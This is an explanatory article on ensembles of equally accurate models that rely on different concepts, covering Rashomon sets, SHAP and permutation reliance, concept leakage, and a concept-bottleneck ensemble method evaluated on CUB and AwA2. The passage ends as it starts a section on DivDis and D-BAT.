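# Ensembles of equally accurate models that rely on different concepts: what they add to robustness and explanation

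## What it means for models to be equally accurate and rely on different concepts

A model's test accuracy is the share of examples held back from training that it labels correctly. It doesn't show which properties of the input the model relies on. A classifier that identifies ducks by their bills can get the same score as one that identifies them by the pond in the background. This difference hardly matters while both are used only on photos like those in the test, but it becomes important when someone photographs a duck on a lawn or asks why a model gave a particular answer.

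A concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "has a bill" or "water in the background". In a table of data, each column is treated as a concept. A model's concept reliance is how much its predictions depend on a given concept. Some researchers now look for equally accurate models that rely on different concepts, and keep several of them as a set or ensemble. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much equally accurate models can differ in concept reliance, and on whether anyone can detect the differences.

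### The Rashomon set

The usual formal object is the Rashomon set. Fix a class of models F (all decision trees of a certain depth, say, or all neural networks of one design), a loss L such as the error rate, and a reference model f_ref, usually the best one available. The set contains every model in the class whose loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than a small tolerance ε:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

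With a reference error of 5% and ε = 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with an error of 6% or less. The mathematics does not determine ε. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lets it depend on the application, while *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment.

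The statistician Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), used the name of Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* for cases where many different models are about equally accurate. In the film, four witnesses agree on the facts of a violent incident but tell very different stories about it. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as examples. No variable appears in all three, only one appears in two of them, and each equation implies a different explanation of what drives the outcome. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from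 different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Breiman meant this mainly as a warning to people who read explanations off a single fitted model. Later work, surveyed in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), applied the idea to robust algorithms and to measuring variable importance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents it more as an advantage, since people can choose among many good models if they exist. The paper's running example is a loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. The table gives test accuracy for four types of model and the factor by which each model's loss grows when the analyst scrambles one column. A value of 1.00 means that scrambling the column doesn't change the loss.

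| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by no more than noise (each has an uncertainty of about two percentage points), but their reliance figures differ by more than that. Scrambling the revolving-credit column raises the logistic regression's loss by 23% and does not change the additive model's loss.

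Rudin and colleagues attribute much of the variety among equally accurate models to noise in the outcomes. Loan defaults, for example, are hard to predict, so many quite different models end up equally accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, cautions that the effect may be weaker on problems without such noise, such as recognizing whether a photo contains a chair. Rudin and colleagues also point to data in which the classes lie so far apart that almost any method separates them. Similarly, when two concepts nearly always occur together in a training set, models can rely on either one.

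Algorithms can now list every small decision tree that meets the accuracy tolerance. This is infeasible for neural networks, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the common substitute, which is to retrain from different random starting weights and discard any model that misses the tolerance. Researchers therefore usually study only a sample of the Rashomon set, made up of models that ordinary training happens to produce.

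In deep learning, the same phenomenon is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance. Across 100 of the paper's language models that differed only in random seeds, accuracy at resolving pronouns stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

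### A worked example with birds and backgrounds

Much of the research on images uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training photos, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training photos, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

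The background is thus a spurious concept, meaning that it predicts the label in training but stops doing so when conditions change. Suppose an idealised model A uses only the bird and misclassifies 5% of birds whatever the background. A second idealised model, B, ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. On photos mixed in the training proportions, B is wrong on exactly the 5% where bird and background don't match, so both models are 95% accurate.

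How often do they give different answers? Whenever two models disagree about a photo, at least one of them must be wrong about it, so the photos on which they disagree all lie among the errors of A and the errors of B. Hence

$$P(f_1 \ne f_2) \le \mathrm{err}(f_1) + \mathrm{err}(f_2)$$

and A and B can disagree on at most 5% + 5% = 10% of photos. They reach 10% only if they never err on the same photo. If A's mistakes have nothing to do with the background, the figure is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Marx and colleagues prove a version for the whole Rashomon set, in which no member can differ from the reference model on more than 2·err(f_ref) + ε of the examples. They also give a toy case that reaches the limit: four linear classifiers, each wrong on 25 of 100 points, any two of which disagree on 50.

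If a coin toss then decides each bird's background, model A remains 95% accurate, but model B's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. The two models now disagree on half of all photos.

Choosing models that often disagree on the test set does not ensure that they rely on different concepts. Suppose a third model, C, like A, uses only the bird and errs on its own independent 5% of photos. A and C disagree on 9.5% of ordinary test photos, exactly as often as A and B, but if the backgrounds changed, A and C would both stay accurate and B would not. Models that rely on different concepts can also agree. Marx and colleagues draw two classifiers that agree on every training point, although one depends mainly on the first variable and the other mainly on the second. So neither accuracy nor prediction disagreement, measured on ordinary test data, can reveal concept reliance diversity, meaning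 how far the members of a set differ in the concepts they rely on.

Real networks come close to the idealised pair. Sagawa and colleagues trained two networks for one pass through the data, one to minimise the average loss and the other to minimise the loss on whichever of the four bird-and-background groups had the highest loss. Average test accuracy, with the groups weighted by their training proportions, was 93.8% for the first and 93.2% for the second. By the bound above, the two can differ on no more than 13% of photos in that mix. However, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% for the first network and 86.0% for the second.

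Worst-group accuracy reveals a reliance on the background that average accuracy hides, but somebody has to suspect the background beforehand and label the photos by it. Training methods have improved since 2019, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports 95.1% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. In the same experiments, a competing method, PDE, scored slightly higher than the paper's method on the original photos, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species inside the rare groups changed. A high worst-group score therefore shows robustness to the shift that the groups describe, but not necessarily to other shifts.

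### Measuring what a model relies on

If ordinary test data can't show which concepts a model relies on, the analyst has to change the input or examine the model's internals. The oldest approach is permutation, in which the analyst shuffles one column among the rows, so that each example gets another example's value, and divides the new loss by the old. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls this ratio model reliance, and its range over a whole Rashomon set model class reliance. The FICO table shows model reliance.

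Permutation works well only when columns are independent. If two predictors are highly correlated, shuffling one of them creates combinations that never occur in the data, and the measured loss depends on how the model extrapolates to them. The standard fix is to shuffle only among examples that are similar in the other predictors. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains why this overcorrects and can substantially underestimate the importance of a predictor that has a close substitute. Waterbirds is an extreme example. If the backgrounds are shuffled only among photos of the same bird type, 95% of waterbirds still have water behind them. Model B, which uses only the background, remains 95% accurate, so its measured reliance on the background is zero.

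Another way to test whether a model relies on a concept is to delete the concept and measure how accuracy changes. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photos, so it clearly relied on backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had also learned to recognise birds, and used that ability once the stronger cue was gone. Anyone who ran only the grey-background test would have concluded that the network relied on the bird. A blank region can also act as a cue. In a related test, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out a handwritten 0 or 1 and noted that a network may still treat the empty space as evidence for "1", since a 1 has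 fewer white pixels.

For tabular data the most widely used measure is the SHAP value, a score for how much one feature pushed a single prediction up or down. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in all, the score of feature j is

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

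The SHAP score of feature j is the average change in the model's expected output when j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The scores for one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. Averaging their absolute sizes over many examples gives a ranking of features for the model as a whole. The same calculation works on named concepts. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies models that predict named concepts and then derive the label from those alone. It measures breadth by counting the distinct concepts that appear in any member's SHAP top ten.

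When two features are highly correlated, SHAP sometimes spreads the credit over both and sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. If two features are interchangeable enough that some good models depend more on the first and others more on the second, no feature ranking can be faithful (match the model it describes), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (rank every pair of features). A stable and complete ranking has to put the same feature on top for all of these models, so it is wrong about those that depend more on the other.

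Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model whose inputs include annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income as the top driver about half the time and debt-to-income ratio the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models reduces these ranking flips to below 1%, but interchangeable features are then reported as tied.

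None of this makes SHAP wrong about any one model, since each retrained model really does depend more on one of the two features. But equally accurate models can differ most in their use of correlated concepts (if water were not correlated with waterbirds, Model B would not be accurate), and permutation importance and SHAP are hardest to interpret for those same concepts. A difference in SHAP rankings between two members might mean that one would stay accurate under a distribution shift that makes the other fail, or it might equally reflect a random choice between two features that will always be correlated.

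The remaining approach compares the networks' internal activity without identifying concepts. Representational similarity analysis, for instance, feeds the same inputs to two networks, records which pairs of inputs produce similar activity in each, and checks how well the two patterns match. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned an easy feature and a hard one and computed both reliably. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, so comparing activity mostly compares easy features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that compute the same difficult function over two sets of features look less like each other than like a network that computes only simple ones.

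Comparing models' internal activity can also miss a real difference in the concepts they rely on. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set of photos in which the background did not predict the type of bird. The refitted model relied mainly on the bird. Its internal activity up to the last layer was identical to the original's, so a comparison there would find no difference.

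### Averaging, selection and comparison

The main argument for seeking diversity is that nobody knows in advance which correlations will stop holding, so a set of models that rely on different concepts is more likely to include one that still works than a set that all rely on the same concept. The main argument against it is that a model made to avoid the most convenient concept may rely on another that is no better, and that the labelled data needed to identify the good models could instead be used to repair a single model, as Kirichenko and colleagues did by refitting one layer. Which argument is stronger depends on how people use the set.

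One option is to average the models, combining their outputs into one prediction. Breiman suggested this as "one possible fix", citing work on toxic chemicals in which an average of many four-variable models was more accurate and more stable than a single one. For averaging to help under a shift, the members' errors must not coincide, and enough of the members must rely on something that still predicts the label. If Model A from the bird example is combined with two models that rely on two different spurious concepts, and both concepts now predict the label no better than a coin toss, a majority vote of the three is right 72.5% of the time. That is better than either of the two added models but far below the 95% of A alone. Averaging probabilities instead of votes could do better or worse, depending on how confident each member is. Fisher and colleagues add that averaging may only replace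 ambiguity among models with ambiguity among ensembles, since many different ensembles may fit the data equally well.

Selection, which keeps one member and discards the rest, avoids the dilution. It requires a good member in the set and information that the original test score lacks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied in accuracy by up to 16% on a breast ultrasound task. Yet scores on validation data, the portion set aside for choosing among models, poorly predicted scores on test data, so choosing the highest validation score among statistically indistinguishable models was effectively arbitrary. The extra information can come from a person who knows the subject. Rudin and colleagues describe tools that let users browse a set of small decision trees and keep one that fits their knowledge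 or meets a fairness requirement. In image work, the information more often comes from labelled photos in which the spurious correlation fails. The Waterbirds validation set includes such photos because Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type equally between land and water, but they point out that validation data in a typical application would be as skewed as the training data.

Comparison means keeping all the members and using their differences as information, for example as a sign that a decision about a particular person depends on an arbitrary choice of model. This can be useful even if no member is right, but the differences must be real rather than artefacts of a reliance measure, and the models examined must cover the set reasonably well. Marx and colleagues warn that sampled models may understate how much members of the full set conflict, so they search the whole set exactly,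 which they can do for linear classifiers. On the COMPAS data, which concern whether defendants reoffend, they found a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but reversed its predictions for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least one classifier within that 1% reversed the best one's prediction.

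## Ten concept bottleneck models trained to use different concepts

The usual way to sample a Rashomon set is to retrain a neural network from different random seeds, but ten networks trained this way can use concepts almost identically. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (posted November 2025, since revised), Feng and colleagues therefore train ten networks together and penalise similarity between them. Concept bottleneck models have named internal concepts, so a reader can look up which ones each network relies on.

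### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of named concepts and predicts the label from those scores alone, whereas an ordinary image classifier predicts the label directly from pixels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to concept scores and f maps those scores to a label. For knee X-rays, their list has ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and the label is a grade of arthritis. For CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photos, the list has 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label is one of 200 species.

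For the birds, f is a single linear layer. It has one weight per concept for each species, and a species' total is the sum of each concept's score times its weight. A reader can therefore see how much "black wing" added to the prediction "crow", which makes this design attractive for comparing models. Users can also correct scores, so a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that score and let f recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

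Training requires photos that carry concept labels as well as class labels. Koh and colleagues compared training the two parts separately with training them jointly to minimise a weighted sum of the label loss and the concept loss. Species error was about 24% with separate training, 19.9% with joint training and 17.5% for a standard network with no concepts. Joint training has a lower error than separate training because it can adjust the concept scores to help predict the label.

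The original attribute labels in the bird data are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photo of that species the same labels. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even in photos where the wings are out of sight.

### Training ten members at once

Feng and colleagues build all ten members on the same frozen backbone, a network that has already learned general image features. In most experiments it is a small vision transformer. Each member has its own low-rank adapters, which are small trainable modules inside every attention block. An adapter keeps a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. For a 384 × 384 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (the rank they use) has 6,144 numbers to train, compared with 147,456 in the full matrix. On top of the backbone,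 each member has one linear layer that scores the concepts and another that turns the scores into a label.

A single objective trains all of these parts together. In outline it is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\;\max_{m}\Bigl(L^{\text{task}}_m + L^{\text{concept}}_m\Bigr) \;+\; \lambda\, S(\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_M)$$

θ_m stands for the trainable parts of member m, and the two losses measure how badly that member predicts the labels and the concepts. S measures how similar the members' vectors of concept scores are, and λ sets the weight of the similarity penalty relative to the prediction losses. Feng and colleagues use λ = 1 for most datasets and 4 for CUB.

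The maximum selects the member that currently has the highest loss. With an average, nine good members could offset one poor one, and the similarity penalty would even favour breaking a model, because a broken model differs from a working one. Minimising the worst loss prevents this. The result is a "slice" of the Rashomon set, here ten models with a tolerance ε of 0.03.

Memory use during training hardly grows with the number of members, because the computer holds the intermediate results of only one member at a time. Ten members trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, needed about 3 GB of memory and 2.9 million trainable weights, compared with 37 GB and 217 million for ten separate full networks.

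*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already combined a minimum accuracy with a requirement for variety. Its method samples many candidate models, discards those below the minimum and then picks a small, varied subset of the rest. Feng and colleagues build the requirement for variety into training, so they don't rely on random sampling to find unusual models.

### What the members rely on

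The experiments cover CIFAR-10, CUB, the animal photos of AwA2 and the celebrity faces of CelebA. Feng and colleagues compare their ten members with three other sets of ten:

- full networks that differ only in their random seeds
- full networks trained jointly with a penalty on similar concept scores
- models that share one concept predictor and differ only in the last layer, with a penalty on similar label predictions

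The main measure is concept coverage, the number of distinct concepts across all the members' lists of top ten concepts by SHAP. Ten members with identical lists would score 10. The new method scored 59 on AwA2 and 61 on CIFAR-10, compared with 43 and 36 for random seeds.

Coverage makes random seeds look more varied than they are. A concept counts if it appears in just one member's list, even in tenth place, so small changes in order near the bottom of the lists add up. Comparing the members' full sets of SHAP values gives a much sharper contrast. The table shows this for AwA2 with a different backbone, ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network), and for CUB with the vision transformer. In both similarity columns, 1 means identical. "Concept-layer similarity" compares how two members' concept scores arrange the same images, and "SHAP similarity" compares which concepts drive their labels.

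| Dataset | Set of ten models | Task accuracy | Prediction disagreement | Concept-layer similarity | SHAP similarity | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | Random seeds | 90.1% | 9.2% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 41 |
| AwA2 | Full networks with concept penalty | 91.0% | 7.9% | 0.35 | 0.13 | 63 |
| AwA2 | Feng and colleagues | 91.9% | 4.6% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 58 |
| CUB | Random seeds | 83.0% | 15.5% | 0.62 | 0.96 | 51 |
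| CUB | Full networks with concept penalty | 79.3% | 20.2% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 58 |
| CUB | Feng and colleagues | 84.2% | 12.5% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 66 |

Ten networks trained from different random seeds use concepts almost identically, with a SHAP similarity of 0.95 or more, so changing the seed is a poor way to sample a Rashomon set. The concept penalty makes the models differ more in the concepts they use, since full networks trained with it also diverge. The adapters mainly reduce the resources needed to train with the penalty.

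The members that differ most in concept use disagree about the label less often than models trained with different random seeds. On AwA2, two of Feng and colleagues' members give different answers on 4.6% of photos, half the rate for two random-seed models, so ranking the sets by prediction disagreement would have wrongly put the random-seed models first. Penalising similar predictions didn't make concept use more varied either. On AwA2, the penalised models with a shared concept predictor had a SHAP similarity of 0.98 and a coverage of only 26, though sharing the predictor left them little room to differ.

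The concept list limits how diverse an ensemble can be. CelebA has only six concepts in these experiments, so every method has a coverage of exactly six, and the members can differ only in how they weigh those concepts.

All the members recognise the tiger in a photo from AwA2, but they rely on different concepts. One relies mainly on "orange" and "stalker", with some help from "jungle" and "bush". Another uses "stripes" and "hunter" and counts "weak" and "vegetation" against a tiger. A third relies mostly on "meat", perhaps because it separates tigers from animals such as sheep and beavers. For a blue whale, one member uses "blue", "big" and "gray", another uses "skimmer" and "solitary", and a third uses mainly "ocean". The third member is relying on the water background, as in the Waterbirds example, but here the concept has a name, so an auditor can find it.

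Feng and colleagues were puzzled that, in one member, "plankton" has a negative weight for tigers and a low score on this photo, yet a strongly positive SHAP value. They suggest that SHAP's approximations or a correlated concept might be responsible, but simple arithmetic is enough to explain it. In a linear layer with the concepts treated as independent, a concept's SHAP value is its weight times its score minus its average score. For example, a weight of −2, a score of 0.1 and an average of 0.4 give −2 × (0.1 − 0.4) = +0.6. The absence of plankton is therefore evidence for a tiger, and a member's top ten can include concepts that the photo doesn't contain, which are also included in coverage.

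### The same signs at different strengths

The objective's goals seem to conflict. The concept loss rewards every member for predicting every concept correctly, and each concept has only one correct answer, so it is not obvious how ten members can all be correct and still have dissimilar concept vectors.

A concept score is normally positive when the model takes the concept to be present and negative when it takes it to be absent. If two members are right about every concept, their scores have the same sign everywhere. Every term in the product of the two vectors is then positive, and their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) cannot fall below zero. It can still get close to zero, though only through differences in strength. Suppose a photo shows an orange, striped animal. One member gives "orange" a score of 5 and "stripes" 0.2, and another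 does the reverse. Both classify both concepts as present, since a score of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 55%. Yet

$$\cos = \frac{5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 5}{5^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{2}{25.04} \approx 0.08$$

Feng and colleagues measure similarity between continuous vectors, so their penalty permits this solution. This holds whether a vector lists all the concepts in one image or one concept's scores across many images. If they had compared yes-or-no answers instead, perfectly correct members would have given identical answers, and members could have reduced the penalty only by making mistakes.

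Real members make mistakes, so they can sometimes differ in sign. Concept accuracy on CUB is about 90%, so by the same reasoning as for labels, two members can give opposite answers on at most about 20% of image–concept pairs. For a photo of a Lazuli Bunting, a small blue songbird, the members all detect "blue primary color" but disagree on "black wing color". For the tiger, their concept probabilities are quite consistent.

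Judging by the table, much of the variety seems to arise later still. On CUB, the members' concept layers are about as similar as those of models trained from different random seeds (0.64 against 0.62), but their SHAP similarity is much lower (0.52 against 0.96). There the members mostly score the concepts alike and differ in the weights that turn scores into species. On AwA2, the concept layers also differ more than those of random seeds, with similarity falling from 0.92 to 0.67. Feng and colleagues also compared the AwA2 adapters layer by layer and found that they stay closely aligned in the early layers and diverge mainly in the last few blocks. The members therefore share most of their basic image processing, as well as the same backbone.

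### Whether the scores mean what their names suggest

All of this takes the concept names at face value. Concept leakage is the standard reason for not doing so. A concept leaks when its score carries information that the concept's own label does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write C_i for the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i for the model's representation of it and Y for the class. Task leakage occurs when

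$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and inter-concept leakage when the representation of concept i contains more about some other concept C_j than the true label of concept i does. Say that "blue wing" is true of two species. If a model gives it a score of 3.1 for one species and 3.4 for the other, both scores correctly mean "blue wing", but the last layer can tell the species apart by the decimals.

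This is a problem for a method that gets its variety from differences in strength, because strength can also carry leaked information. *Parameter-Efficient Construction* uses joint training and continuous scores, both of which are known to allow leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or its class, and then retraining the model. If the model still predicts the class well, it must be using something other than the concepts. In the same set of tests, label-free models, which get their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators, leaked strongly through their continuous scores.

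*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed audit for CUB. It tested how well ordinary classifiers could identify the species using only the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photo. The best classifier reached 37.5%, while the ten members in the table average 84%. Much of the members' accuracy must therefore come from something other than the recorded attributes. This doesn't prove leakage, because yes-or-no labels leave out legitimate detail, such as exactly how blue or how curved a feature is, and the annotators made errors.

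Saralajew and colleagues trace much of it to the species-level labels. If every photo of a species has the same concept labels, a network can recognise the species by any means and then output the labels for that species. It would reach 100% concept accuracy without checking any of the concepts in the photo. Their experiments suggest that networks do something similar. When they restricted a network to computing each concept score from a small patch of the photo, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores dropped from 72% to 43%, and to 16% with the smallest patches, though they note that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size. They then checked where in the photo each score came from. With species-level labels, the strongest response lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network was mostly using the head, which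 is very informative about the species, to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail.

Of the members that Feng and colleagues examined on the Lazuli Bunting, one depends almost entirely on "blue back color" and "blue under tail color", and another on "blue nape color" and "blue wing color". These concepts name different parts of the bird, but if all four scores come from the head, both members rely on the same pixels, and a leaf in front of the head would mislead both. The problem is clearer with the AwA2 concepts. "Meat", "hunter" and "solitary" aren't visible in an ordinary portrait of an animal, so a network can score them only by recognising the species or something that tends to accompany it. A member that relies on "meat" and one that relies on "orange" might therefore both be using the orange fur.

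A direct check would be to hide the relevant body part and see whether the concept's score falls. Saralajew and colleagues did this for two other concept models by blurring body parts. In the patch-based model, blurring the part lowered the concept's score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of one number, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034, even though the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes earlier masking experiments in which bottleneck models also kept predicting concepts that the mask completely covered.

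Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field judges leakage too harshly. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model will need some leakage. For example, if a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle with reptiles. He argues that such leakage can be benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and that developers can train for this by also minimising the label error that remains after all the concepts are corrected.

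That is a reasonable defence of a single model meant to be accurate and correctable. It helps much less here because the members of this set are supposed to differ in the concepts they use, and the concept names are the only evidence that they do. If the scores contain a lot of unnamed species information, the SHAP values still correctly identify which scores drive the label, but they no longer show what in the photo the model depends on.

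These members are probably less exposed to one leakage problem. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that on noisy images, a person's corrections help concept embedding models much less, because leaked information corrupted by the noise stays in the concept's vector after the correction. In a plain bottleneck with one number per concept, a correction overwrites the number and any information that leaked into it. The members built by Feng and colleagues resemble the plain kind because they have a single label weight per concept.

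### Three uses of the set

Feng and colleagues try three practical uses. In one, the set abstains when its members disagree and leaves the decision to a person. They report that comparing members this way makes abstention reliable, but their figures suggest a limit, because a second model can expose a mistake only by giving a different answer. On AwA2 with the ResNet-18 backbone, members have an average error of 8.1% and two of them disagree on 4.6% of photos, so a second member can expose at most 4.6 of those 8.1 points. Two models trained from different random seeds have an error of 9.9% and disagree on 9.2% of photos, so the second can expose up to 9.2 of those 9.9 points. These are upper limits rather than measured results, and ten members will catch more mistakes than two. But models trained from different random seeds may work as well or better for abstention, since the concept penalty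 produces models that reach the same answer from different concepts.

Developers can also use the set to select a fairer member. On CelebA, Feng and colleagues measured each member's equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between two groups of people in the share of actual positive cases that the model detects. The gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. A developer who had trained only one model could have got a gap at either extreme without knowing it, and choosing from the set involves almost no loss of accuracy.

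It's less clear that concept diversity explains the range of gaps. On CelebA, all members use the same six concepts, and their SHAP similarity with the vision transformer is 0.87. D'Amour and colleagues found a wide spread in gender associations among language models that differed only in their seeds, so the range of gaps here should be compared with the range across ten random seeds. The lowest of ten gaps is also partly luck. If each group had 1,000 positive cases and the model detected 80% of them, chance alone would give the measured gap a standard error of about 0.018. A gap of 0.059 would then be distinguishable from zero, but a member with a gap of 0.001 might be no fairer than one with a gap of 0.02. Anyone who selects a member for its low gap should measure that gap again on people whose data weren't used in the selection.

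The remaining use of the set is to separate classes that look alike. Classifiers confuse Indigo Buntings with Blue Grosbeaks because both are blue songbirds. Using the set raised accuracy from 88.67% to 92.00% on the Indigo Bunting and from 72.67% to 81.33% on the Blue Grosbeak.

The CUB test set has 5,794 photos, or about 29 per species (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, 2026). For a species with 30 photos, each photo accounts for 3.33 percentage points of accuracy. None of the four percentages above corresponds to a whole number of photos out of 30 (72.67% would be 21.8 photos), but all are whole multiples of 1/150, which fits an average over five or ten models on 30 photos each. The Indigo Bunting gain is therefore equivalent to one photo, and the Blue Grosbeak gain to between two and three. At an accuracy of 73% on 30 photos, the standard error is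 about eight points, roughly the size of the larger gain. Testing both versions on the same photos removes some of this noise, but among 200 species, a few would improve by this much through chance alone. Using a member whose concepts distinguish two similar birds is sensible, but these numbers can't show that it works.

### Distribution shift

None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, measures accuracy under distribution shift. The main text only suggests that an ensemble might be robust because its members rely on different concepts. Evidence for this has to come from other work, and the closest concerns single bottleneck models.

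Koh and colleagues ran one such test in 2020. They cut the CUB birds out of their photos and, for training, pasted each species onto its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. They then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. A standard network misclassified 63% of the test photos, and bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues argue that because several species share each concept, a concept like "black wing" appears in front of many backgrounds during training, and no single background predicts it well. They call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

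The whale example shows how the protection can fail. In AwA2, "ocean" is itself on the concept list, so a bottleneck model can rely explicitly on the background. A penalty on similar concept vectors pushes members to spread over the whole list, including spurious concepts. If a whale turns up on a beach, the member that uses "blue" and "big" might still recognise it and the "ocean" member probably won't. Selecting the right member would then help, but someone would have to know which one it is. Both could still fail if the network had learned the "big" score from photos of the sea and that score partly reflected species rather than size.

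Zhang and colleagues tested single bottleneck models on images degraded by noise, blur, fog or missing pixels. At the harshest setting, average accuracy on CUB fell from 75–78% to 16–29%, depending on the model. The explanations changed even more, with a different concept scoring highest in 89–100% of photos. The SHAP rankings that Feng and colleagues' method produces on clean photos may therefore not describe the same models on degraded ones.

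Zhang and colleagues also found that some concepts are much more stable than others. They measured how much each concept's score changed when they corrupted the training photos, then dropped the least stable concepts and retrained only the last layer. This raised accuracy on moderately corrupted CUB photos by 1.8 to 9.5 points over the original model. Models using random subsets of the same size always did worse than the original. The choice of concepts therefore affects robustness, but the gain came from selecting them for stability. The penalty in *Parameter-Efficient Construction* rewards members for differing from one another, whether their concepts are stable or fragile.

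## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data: DivDis and D-BAT

Feng and colleagues' concept penalty needs a list of named concepts, and most image datasets don't have one. Two methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, work without a list. They train models to give the same answers on labelled photos and different answers on a separate set of unlabelled photos.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced DivDis, explains the idea with cows and camels. In the labelled photos, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the ground both get every photo right, so the labelled photos can't distinguish them. Given a photo of a cow in the desert, the first predicts "cow" and the second "camel", and we can detect this disagreement without a label for the photo.

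### Why ordinary training keeps finding the same concept

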